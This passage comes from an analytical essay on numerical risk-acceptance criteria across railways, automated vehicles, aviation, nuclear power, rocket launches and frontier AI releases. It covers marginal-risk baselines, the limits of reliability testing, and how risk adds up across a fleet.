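For someone who spends 500 hours a year on trains, this is 2 in 100 million per hour. The yearly figure is ten times stricter than HSE's limit for the public and ten times laxer than its "broadly acceptable" level. It is 20 times the NRC's objective for early deaths near a reactor. The NRC set that objective at 0.1 per cent of an average risk, while the yearly figure here is 5 per cent of the lowest risk.

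Basing the limit on the healthiest age group keeps it from becoming laxer just because a population is older. But the starting figure is out of date. In many European countries, fewer than 1 in 10,000 children of that age now die each year from any cause, so repeating the calculation with current data would at least halve the limit.

The limit is stricter for systems that could kill many people at once. In the version that accompanied the railway standard EN 50126, the limit is 1 in 100,000 for systems that could kill up to about 100 people, and it falls as the possible number of deaths rises beyond that. If it fell in proportion, a system that could kill 1,000 people would have a limit of 1 in a million. Dying is no worse for a passenger because others die too, so this adjustment adds a concern about societal risk to a limit on individual risk.

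The figure of 20 systems is as uncertain as aviation's hundred failure conditions. Even if it is right, 20 systems that each use their full allowance would together double the child's natural risk of death, and 60 would quadruple it. What counts as one system is also unclear. A railway could have one allowance, or its trains, signals and level crossings could each have their own.

### What European railway law requires

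Neither criterion is binding on railways across Europe. CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, covers both criteria and ALARP in an annex to *Railway Applications* (2017), the second part of EN 50126. The annex is for information only, and the standard sets no numeric targets for particular railway applications.

EU Regulation 402/2013 (European Commission, 2013) lets a company show that the risk from a significant change is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The company chooses the method, and the independent assessor may not impose one.

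The comparison resembles GAMAB. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) gives the example of station platforms, which builders have made in much the same way for more than 170 years. However long its history, the reference must have proved acceptably safe in use under the regulation, so that it would "still qualify for approval" today. A company therefore can't justify a new design by copying an old one that regulators would now reject.

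Explicit estimates need a number to aim for. Braband (2007), in *A Harmonised Risk Acceptance Criterion for Technical Systems in European Railways*, proposed one from inside the industry. Braband worked for Siemens, and the manufacturers' association UNIFE had already agreed to the proposal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) now contains two design targets:

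- If a failure could lead directly to an accident that affects many people and kills several, it may happen at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour.
- If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the ceiling is 10⁻⁷.

Each target applies to a single function of an electrical or electronic system, such as the emergency braking command, and not to purely mechanical parts or a country's railway as a whole. Jovicic (2017), in *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)*, notes that the targets are similar to civil aviation's safety levels and that companies do not have to use them. Their main attraction is that a system approved on this basis in one member state can be used in another without a new risk assessment if the operating conditions are the same. As in aviation, the targets cover only random hardware failures, not design or software errors.

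A company may use a less strict target if another safeguard can prevent the failure from causing an accident. For example, a detector that warns of overheated axle bearings can fail harmlessly while the bearings are cool. If bearings overheat dangerously once in 100,000 hours, a detector that misses one case in 10,000 would keep the accident rate at 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The targets can also be compared with the German criterion. Suppose a function fails at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour and each failure kills everyone on the train. A passenger who travels 500 hours a year has a 5 in 10 million chance of dying from such a failure that year. Twenty such functions would use up the whole German allowance of 1 in 100,000, even though each meets the European target.

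The European Union Agency for Railways' *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment* still presents the 2013 regulation and the design targets as the method in use. Driverless main-line trains are a difficult case for it. According to *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023), there were no standards yet for how these trains detect obstacles, so developers had to compare the train with a reference system or estimate the risk explicitly. An explicit estimate needs data on factors such as timetables, braking, the route and the likelihood of obstacles. If the reference is a human driver, the train may pass the comparison easily, because even an alert driver often cannot stop a train in time.

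### Which human driver?

A common criterion for automated driving is a "positive risk balance", which *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines as a lower risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. Engineers estimate the risk by adding up the expected harm from each traffic situation. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports growing interest in the criterion and links work on a new international standard to a German ethics commission's 2017 recommendations.

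When engineers compare an automated car with human drivers, the result depends on which drivers they choose. Accident statistics include drunk, tired and reckless drivers. Suppose drivers as a whole cause 3 deaths per billion kilometres and careful, sober ones cause 1.5. An automated car that causes 2 would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one.

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for cars, buses, coaches and lorries. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. Vehicles in Britain travel about 530 billion kilometres a year, and about 1,600 people die on the country's roads. At an average speed of 50 kilometres an hour, that is about 1.5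 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so the European figure is about a third lower than the British average.

Britain chose a stricter comparison but attached no number to it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Courts already apply a similar test to individual mistakes in careless driving cases, but there are no statistics on how often careful and competent drivers crash. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

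In France, a new automated road transport system must be compared with an existing automated system, not with ordinary drivers. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) requires the reference system to have at least two years of good service. Operators may not count the safety gained when people or goods move from conventional road transport. A driverless shuttle could therefore be twice as safe as human drivers and still fail to match its reference. If no suitable automated system exists, the operator has to analyse the risks in detail, which is more demanding for the first operators and could delay a service that would save lives.

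### How much does an AI model add?

AI developers often ask about marginal risk, the extra risk from releasing a model compared with a baseline such as web search, textbooks or models already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating this risk for models that anyone can download.

Suppose researchers ask volunteers to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. Of 100 people with only the internet, 5 succeed. Of another 100 who can also use the new model, 8 succeed, so the model adds 3 percentage points. If the comparison group could also use a rival's model and 7 succeeded, the new model would add only 1 point. The new model is equally capable in both comparisons, so a developer can make a model look safer by choosing a more dangerous baseline.

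Supporters have good reasons to use the current baseline. A release decision should depend on what the release would change. If people can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model denies its benefits to legitimate users and prevents little harm. The comparison also makes test results more informative, because a model that describes a dangerous method may only be repeating a textbook. Kapoor and colleagues found that many studies of misuse had not shown that open models added to the existing risk. A careful developer that holds back alone may also lose users to a less careful one.

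The baseline moves with each release. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain disaster is 1 in 1,000 before any of these models exist, and developers accept an increase of up to 10 per cent over the current level. The first release raises the risk to 1.1 in 1,000 and the second to 1.21. After 20 releases it is 6.7 in 1,000, although every developer passed the test. If the baseline had been fixed at the original risk, the second release would have failed.

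Total risk can also rise when each developer's contribution appears to be zero. If two companies release equally dangerous models at the same time, each can correctly argue that withdrawing its own would make little difference while the other remained available. But together the releases may have made an attack much easier. Parfit also described this error in *Reasons and Persons*, where he argued that an act that does no harm by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

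Some company policies take rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards, but OpenAI would be judging only the risk added by its own adjustment. Several companies could each judge correctly that their own adjustment added little risk and still raise the total substantially between them.

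Risk can still drift upward under GAMAB. If engineers could measure safety only to within 10 per cent, each new metro might be 10 per cent more dangerous than its reference without anyone noticing, and the tenth new metro could be 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. To guard against this, the French rule also requires designers to account for current standards, which usually become stricter, and rejects references with a poor record. A rival's AI model would often fail these tests, since developers tend to replace leading models well before they have been in service for two years. Finding a comparable use is also hard. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people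 could misuse their systems.

The comparison also means something different when a new system adds to existing ones instead of replacing them. A metro operator that replaces old trains with equally safe ones leaves the total risk about the same. A new AI model is often used alongside older ones, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. A new model that is as dangerous as the existing ones can therefore increase the total risk, for example by giving attackers another set of safeguards to try to defeat.

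A fixed baseline would reveal this growth, but it isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because withholding one model doesn't remove the risk that others have already added. Developers need the current baseline to estimate what their own release would change. Someone also has to compare the total risk with its level at a fixed date, and a single developer would struggle to do that because it can neither inspect nor control its rivals' models.

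## Can such small probabilities be verified?

Before an aircraft enters service, engineers can't verify a figure like one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because the tests would take hundreds of thousands of years. They can measure how often individual parts fail, and after decades of operation they can check whether a calculated accident rate was roughly right. Getting from those measurements to the target depends entirely on assumptions, above all that safeguards fail independently and that analysts have thought of every way an accident could begin.

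### How long a test would take

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). After a clean run, statisticians ask what failure rate would have made such luck only 5 per cent likely:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n.

At 95 per cent confidence, 3,000 hours of operation without a failure supports a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 hours. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

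Testing many copies at once shortens the wait. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. The first failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought developers could rarely afford more than ten. Aircraft in service build up hours faster, but even 10,000 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a century to reach 3 billion hours.

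Systems that act only occasionally are easier to test, because engineers can simulate the rare demands in quick succession. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need about 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. For a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which rarely has to act, 30,000 successful simulated demands would support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume a lower probability than this for safety-critical software.

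Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject eighteen years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They reported that the protection system of a reactor proposed for Britain was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands. They accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But the main doubt is then whether the test itself can be trusted, including the program that marks each result as right or wrong.

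### Debugging and duplicate programs

Developers usually repair the faults that testing reveals, which makes software more reliable, but the improvement slows as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 data from a command and control system, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six programs to the reliability a flight computer needs, and found that the last necessary repair alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

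Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version errs on one input in a million, and the errors are independent, two versions will err together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. This calculation doesn't hold if the versions share weaknesses, and experimental evidence suggests they do. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even teams that never communicate will get some of the same inputs wrong, because some inputs are harder than others.

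Testing can expose shared errors when they are common but can't rule out rare ones. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would have about an 8 per cent chance of revealing a joint failure. Anyone who then assumed that the versions failed independently would believe the system was about 300 times safer than it was.

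A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next system. If a method has produced ten successful systems in a row and nothing else is known about it, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. A 1 in 12 chance of falling short is too high for flight software.

### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and revises it as results come in. To an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system, one that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000. The observer could conclude from such a short test that the system would probably last a million hours only if they had believed nearly as much before the test.

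Later researchers looked for prior beliefs that an assessor could justify. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini suggested treating careful development as evidence that a program contains no dangerous faults. A faultless program never fails, however long it runs, so if assessors are 90 per cent sure that a program is faultless, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of running without failure for the whole life of the aircraft type.

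Past operation then reduces the worry about the other 10 per cent. Even if a faulty program has the failure rate that is worst for the prediction, 1,000 flights without failure now imply at least a 97 per cent chance of another 1,000, and about a 94 per cent chance of another 5,000. Rushby and colleagues think this may explain how aviation can certify an aircraft type after perhaps 1,000 test flights, when a successful type may make a billion flights. Certifiers only need confidence in the first few months of a small fleet, and those months provide evidence for the larger fleet that follows. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars.

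The method spreads the risk over time but doesn't remove it. If the program is faulty, the fault may first appear on a flight carrying passengers. The 90 per cent figure also needs evidence, and Rushby and colleagues could only propose ways to estimate it, such as asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems would ever fail. Software without coding errors is still dangerous if its specification is dangerous, as it was for MCAS on the 737 MAX.

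Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much road testing a prior belief can replace. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. With no prior belief, a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse. They then supposed that engineers were already 90 per cent confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver. Even under the least favourable detailed belief consistent with that confidence, the car would need only 69 million miles. The requirement falls so far because the test only has to raise confidence from 90 to 95 per cent. With a prior confidence of 10 per cent, it rises to 476 million miles.

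Software updates weaken this evidence. After the old version has driven the 69 million miles, Zhao and colleagues require another 19 million from a new version if engineers are 99 per cent sure it is at least as safe. If they are only 80 per cent sure, the new version needs about 170 million, more than the old one did. No amount of clean driving can support a claim of more than the hundredfold improvement the engineers started with, because they had no evidence for anything beyond it.

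*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers test runs that may not be independent. If prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor can then attribute a long series of successes to a system that is not quite good enough, and become less confident as the series grows. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case predictions for wider sets of prior beliefs. This work still does not make a probability of one in a billion testable. The standard behind safety integrity levels highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

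### Core melts in 20,000 reactor-years

Nuclear power has a long enough record for a rough check. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* puts civil experience at around 20,000 reactor-years. Three severe core melt accidents occurred in that time: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, bringing the total to five cores.

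Counting cores gives one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, and counting accidents gives one in about 6,700. The first figure is the natural one to compare with a core damage frequency, which is also per reactor. But one tsunami disabled all three Fukushima units, so their melts were not independent, and a statistical test should count them as one event. Fuel also melted on a smaller scale at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. If the definition of a melt includes these, the number of accidents doubles to six, or one in about 3,300 reactor-years.

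The table shows how surprising three accidents would be if reactors had, on average, matched various calculated frequencies or criteria.

| Core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (American objective) | 2 | 32 per cent |
| 1 in 20,000 (*Reactor Safety Study*, 1975) | 1 | 8 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 (common criterion for new plants) | 0.2 | 1 in 870 |
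| 1 in a million (Dutch limit) | 0.02 | 1 in 760,000 |

The record is therefore compatible with an average of one in 10,000 but very hard to reconcile with one in 100,000. Three accidents are too few to estimate the average much more precisely, and the 95 per cent range for its true value runs from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,300.

The industry replies that the average describes plants that no longer exist in the same form. Chernobyl's reactor could surge in power under certain conditions and had no Western-style containment. After Three Mile Island, American operators got better training and instruments, and after Fukushima many plants added flood protection and portable pumps and generators. This is a fair objection to using the historical rate to forecast a new reactor's risk. But even without Chernobyl and other reactors of its type, the record includes two accidents, or roughly one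 in 10,000 reactor-years. The industry could also have truthfully made the same reply in 1980 and in 1987, and each time another accident followed from a cause that the earlier repairs had not addressed.

Operating experience will not soon prove the newer plants' figures either. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, counts 415 reactors in operation. If all of them were new designs, they would have to run for about 720 years without a core melt to support a figure of one in 100,000 per reactor-year at 95 per cent confidence.

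### Separate teams and the same plant

When accidents are too rare to test a risk estimate, researchers can at least check whether different analysts reach the same one. Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had eleven teams assess an ammonia storage plant, and their risk estimates differed widely (Amendola et al., 1992). About a decade later, seven teams repeated the exercise on another ammonia store in a project called ASSURANCE. Their frequency estimates for the same accident sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, although they largely agreed on which accidents would be the worst.

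The disagreement came partly from the choice of failure data and partly from judgement about what could go wrong. Either could decide whether a plant passes. If the target is one in 100,000 a year and two competent teams calculate one in 10,000 and one in a million, the result depends on which team the company hires. Such a wide spread means that most of the estimates were wrong, though agreement would not have proved them right, because all the teams could have used the same mistaken data.

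NASA's own staff had a similar disagreement about the Space Shuttle. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on a given flight. Working engineers gave figures around 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose one. Feynman pointed out that about 1 in 25 earlier rockets had failed, and thought that special care might reduce the failure rate to slightly below 1 in 100.

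NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time the programme ended in 2011. The chance of two or more losses would have been about 39 per cent if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. NASA had defended its low estimate partly by arguing that a vehicle carrying people had to be very reliable, treating the requirement as evidence that the shuttle met it.

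### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why very low estimates deserve particular suspicion. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving the risk on the condition that its own argument is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

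Suppose the argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, suppose the catastrophe still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the risk. The overall risk is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Making the original calculation more precise, or finding that it should have been one in a trillion, would barely change the overall risk.

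A 1 in 1,000 chance that a risk estimate is flawed is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though such errors can kill. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A risk estimate may also be wrong because the model leaves out something important or the theory behind it is mistaken.

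Ord and colleagues accept that an error in an ordinary estimate could make the risk look too high as easily as too low. But an estimate of one in a billion is so close to zero that almost any other value would be higher. They also say that a second, independent argument can help. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. As with duplicate software, the improvement depends on whether the two arguments could share a mistake.

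The weak point is that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the overall risk would also be about 2 in a billion. So the formula shows which two guesses a very low figure depends on, but not the true risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to courts, and mentions a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge would learn more from how physicists reached that figure and who had checked it than from its size.

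Reactor estimates can be nearly as extreme. Zheng and colleagues report that Japanese utilities put the core damage frequency from particular external events, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁰ per reactor-year. At the lowest frequency, a reactor would suffer such damage once in 10 billion years on average, about twice the age of the Earth. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that geologists have badly misjudged a site, and the true frequency in that case is 1 in 10,000 per year, this possibility alone adds 10⁻⁷ per year to the expected frequency, a thousand times the lowest estimate.

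### What does support the numbers

The best evidence is on the failure rates of individual parts. A fleet of plants with 500 similar pumps, each started once a month, records 6,000 starts a year, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about six failures a year. The OECD survey by Gordon and colleagues lists Canada, India and Romania as requiring important safety systems to fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and 3,000 successes in a row would support a claim that a system meets that target. But routine tests don't reproduce every condition of an accident. The emergency generators at Fukushima could start on an ordinary day, but most of them failed when seawater flooded the buildings.

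Near misses add to the evidence because they are much more common than accidents. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Nobody gave the operators at Three Mile Island an effective warning, and the same sequence melted part of the core there 18 months later.

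The NRC has since run a programme that searches operating reports for such precursors. Analysts estimate the chance that each event would have led to core damage, and count it as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. Adding up these chances gives a check on the calculated frequencies. If 1,000 reactor-years produce five events that each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to core damage, the implied frequency is 0.05 per 1,000 reactor-years, or one in 20,000 reactor-years. The check is only partly independent, since the chance assigned to each event comes from the same kind of model as the calculated frequencies.

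Aviation collects near misses on a larger scale. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics, which now receives about 100,000 reports a year. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, which removes one reason to stay silent. Reports are useful only if someone acts on them. Before the Challenger accident, shuttle engineers had found on several flights that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but NASA came to treat the damage as acceptable because the shuttles had returned safely.

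Inspections check whether a plant still matches the assumptions in its model. At Davis-Besse in 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. A calculation that assumed a sound lid would not have revealed the damage. The NRC later estimated that the plant had faced a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage that year, 60 times the American objective.

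Risk models can be useful even when their totals are unreliable, because comparing two weaknesses in one plant takes less accuracy than estimating an absolute frequency. If every estimate is ten times too low, the order stays the same. The *Reactor Safety Study* underestimated its uncertainties, but it concluded that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident four years later involved a small leak and human error. Zheng and colleagues likewise value risk assessment mainly as a way to find hidden vulnerabilities.

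Rankings become unreliable when some estimates are further off than others. In the ASSURANCE project, ranking accidents by probability could give a completely different order from ranking them by severity alone. A ranking also can't account for hazards that analysts leave out. Zheng and colleagues blame the Fukushima accident partly on safety assessments that did not account for rare, severe external hazards. They note that the plant's operator had an opportunity in 2008 to build defences against a larger tsunami but postponed the work.

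## What happens when many units each meet the target?

A growing fleet has more accidents, even if every unit in it meets its target. Suppose each of N units has the same small probability p of an accident in a year, and accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident among them over T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

If each unit has probability p of an accident in a year, and accidents are independent, a fleet of N units gets through T years without one with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The probability of at least one accident is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(NT). When this is small, it is close to NpT, the expected number of accidents.

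The World Nuclear Association counts about 440 operable reactors. If each had a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, there would be an average of 0.044 core melts a year, or one about every 23 years. The chance of at least one melt would be 36 per cent within ten years and 83 per cent within 40.

This arithmetic became politically awkward in the United States. In 1986, soon after Chernobyl, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Complacency on Nuclear Safety* drew on studies of several plants to estimate a 45 per cent chance of at least one meltdown among the country's 100 plants in the next 20 years. That implies about 3 meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years. At 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance would have been 18 per cent. Replying in 1990 to a letter about a similar forecast, the NRC urged "considerable caution" in relying on averages from estimates it had submitted in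 1985. No American core melted in the 20 years after the article, but its forecast implied a 55 per cent chance of that, so the outcome does little to settle who was right.

### Working backwards from a fleet

One way to set a target for each reactor is to divide the tolerable accident rate for all reactors by the number of reactors expected. The Atomic Industrial Forum did roughly this in 1981, when it wanted to limit accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to about one in several decades. For example, one accident in 40 years among 250 reactors is a rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years.

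The target for each reactor depends on a forecast of how many reactors will operate. The United States ended up with about 100, so a target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year allows about one accident a century. With 1,000 reactors, the same target would have allowed one every ten years, and limiting accidents to one every 40 years would have required a target of 1 in 40,000.

According to the NRC, General Atomic's boundary of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years marked off accidents with at least an even chance of happening during the whole American nuclear programme. The company set two further boundaries, at 1 in 100,000 for accidents with a 10 per cent chance and 1 in a million for those with a 1 per cent chance. Solving the formula for the number of reactor-years gives about 6,900, 10,500 and 10,000 respectively, so the three boundaries, rounded to powers of ten, fit a single programme of very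 roughly 10,000 reactor-years.

Other targets don't limit the fleet's total risk. The Forum also proposed a ceiling of 0.1 deaths a year for every 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. At today's world capacity of about 405,000 megawatts, that would allow about 40 deaths a year, and the number would rise with every new plant. The NRC's health objectives limit the risk to people living near a plant, which doesn't change when a reactor is built in another state. The objectives are a sensible way to protect neighbours, but a country could meet them at every plant and still have frequent meltdowns if it built enough reactors.

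The NRC's 1986 policy set an aim for the whole country but didn't put a number on it. The Commission wanted reasonable assurance that severe core damage "will not occur at a U.S. nuclear power plant", partly because an accident could erode public confidence in all plants. Four years later, it endorsed a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year for each reactor. If 100 reactors ran for 40 years at that frequency, there would be a 33 per cent chance of at least one such accident. If "reasonable assurance" means a 95 per cent chance of none, each reactor would need a frequency of about 1 in 78,000 per year, nearly eight times stricter than the benchmark.

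### Several reactors on one site

The formula assumes that accidents are independent, which is a poor assumption for reactors on the same site. Suppose a site has four reactors. Each melts down once in 100,000 years because of its own faults, and an earthquake melts down all four once in 100,000 years. Each reactor then has a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year, so the four add up to eight meltdowns in 100,000 years. But these eight meltdowns happen in only five accidents, four involving one reactor and one involving all four.

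For a given accident frequency per reactor, shared causes make accidents rarer but larger. An accident at four reactors can also be more than four times as hard to control as an accident at one, because one workforce has to deal with all the reactors at once. At Fukushima, hydrogen from unit 3 flowed through shared pipework into unit 4 and exploded there, although unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor.

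Regulators have traditionally set goals for each reactor, largely because analysts assessed each one separately. Gordon and colleagues report that the Fukushima accident increased interest in the risk from whole sites, but that countries are still working out how to set goals for them. South Korea calculates the risk of early death for each reactor and allows 5 in 10 million a year. Someone living beside six reactors that each just met this limit could face a risk of 30 in 10 million a year. Britain calculates a neighbour's risk of death for the whole site, so the combined risk from six reactors has to stay within one limit. Its target for accidents that kill 100 people also covers the whole site, but its targets for radiation doses from accidents apply to each facility separately.

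Pools of spent fuel add to a site's risk without adding a reactor, and some regulators now include them in a wider measure called fuel damage frequency. Counting melts could overstate the risk from small modular reactors, which companies plan to install in groups. Twelve small reactors that each melt once in 100,000 years would have twelve times as many melts as one large reactor that melts at the same rate, but each melt might involve only a twelfth of the fuel. The guidance for advanced reactors that the NRC endorsed in 2020 sets its two health limits per plant-year instead of per reactor-year.

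### More flights at the same rate

British regulators originally allowed aircraft systems to cause one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts flying in 2025 at 78.3 million hours, excluding smaller jets and those built in China and the former Soviet Union. At the original rate, system failures would cause about eight severe accidents a year. The jets in Boeing's count had only 31 fatal accidents from all causes between 2016 and 2025, or about three a year, so aviation is doing much better than the allowance. (Boeing left out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because its cause was still undetermined.)

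If the accident rate stays the same and traffic doubles, the number of accidents doubles too. Boeing's comparison of the last two decades shows that departures rose by 22 per cent and the accident rate fell by 35 per cent, so the number of accidents fell by about 20 per cent. An 18 per cent fall in the rate would have kept the number level. In 2025, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, the accident rate was 4 per cent above its five-year average, but the number of accidents, 51, was 16 per cent above its average because there were more flights.

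Passengers care mainly about the accident rate, because it determines how dangerous their own flight is. Governments and airlines also have to care about the number of accidents, because frequent crashes make people doubt the whole industry. In 1997 a White House commission called for cutting the US fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years, partly because of forecasts that growing traffic would otherwise make crashes far more frequent.

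The FAA's rule for catastrophic failures has a similar ambiguity. The agency meant "extremely improbable" to describe a failure that nobody expects on any airliner covered by the standard, but it applies the test separately to each aircraft type it approves. If 20 types each had a 5 per cent chance of such a failure over their lifetimes, the chance of at least one failure would be 64 per cent.

### Rocket launches

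Under the American rules for commercial space flight, in the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, an operator may launch only if the expected number of public casualties from that launch is no more than 0.0001 (1 in 10,000). A casualty is a death or serious injury, and the total covers falling debris, toxic gases and distant blast effects. A 2016 rule in the Federal Register gave re-entry a separate allowance, so a spacecraft that launches and returns can use one allowance for each phase.

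The rule sets no yearly cap on risk. If every launch carried the maximum allowed risk, 20 launches a year would cause an average of one public casualty every 500 years, and 1,000 launches a year would cause one every ten years. The limit for any one person is 1 in a million per launch, so someone near a spaceport with 100 launches a year could face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. The FAA sometimes limits the number of launches for other reasons. In 2025, after an environmental review, it allowed SpaceX up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas, which also limits the yearly risk there.

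In 2014 the IAASS, an international space-safety association, argued for the limit of 1 in 10,000 per launch partly on the basis of total yearly risk. It wanted space flight, under the conditions of the time, to pose a third of the collective risk that ordinary aviation poses to people on the ground. But the yearly total also depends on the number of launches. If launches increase tenfold, the limit per launch has to become ten times stricter to keep the same total.

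### What should count as one unit of AI?

Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of a reactor-year or a flight. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per release, and developers worldwide make 20 releases a year. Over a decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 200 releases is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. The table applies the same 1 in 10,000 limit to other units, using invented figures for the size of the industry.

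| Unit | Assumption | Units in ten years | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer for one year | 5 developers | 50 | 0.5 per cent |
| One release | 20 releases a year | 200 | 2 per cent |
| One model in use for one year | 20 releases a year, each used for 3 years | 600 | 6 per cent |
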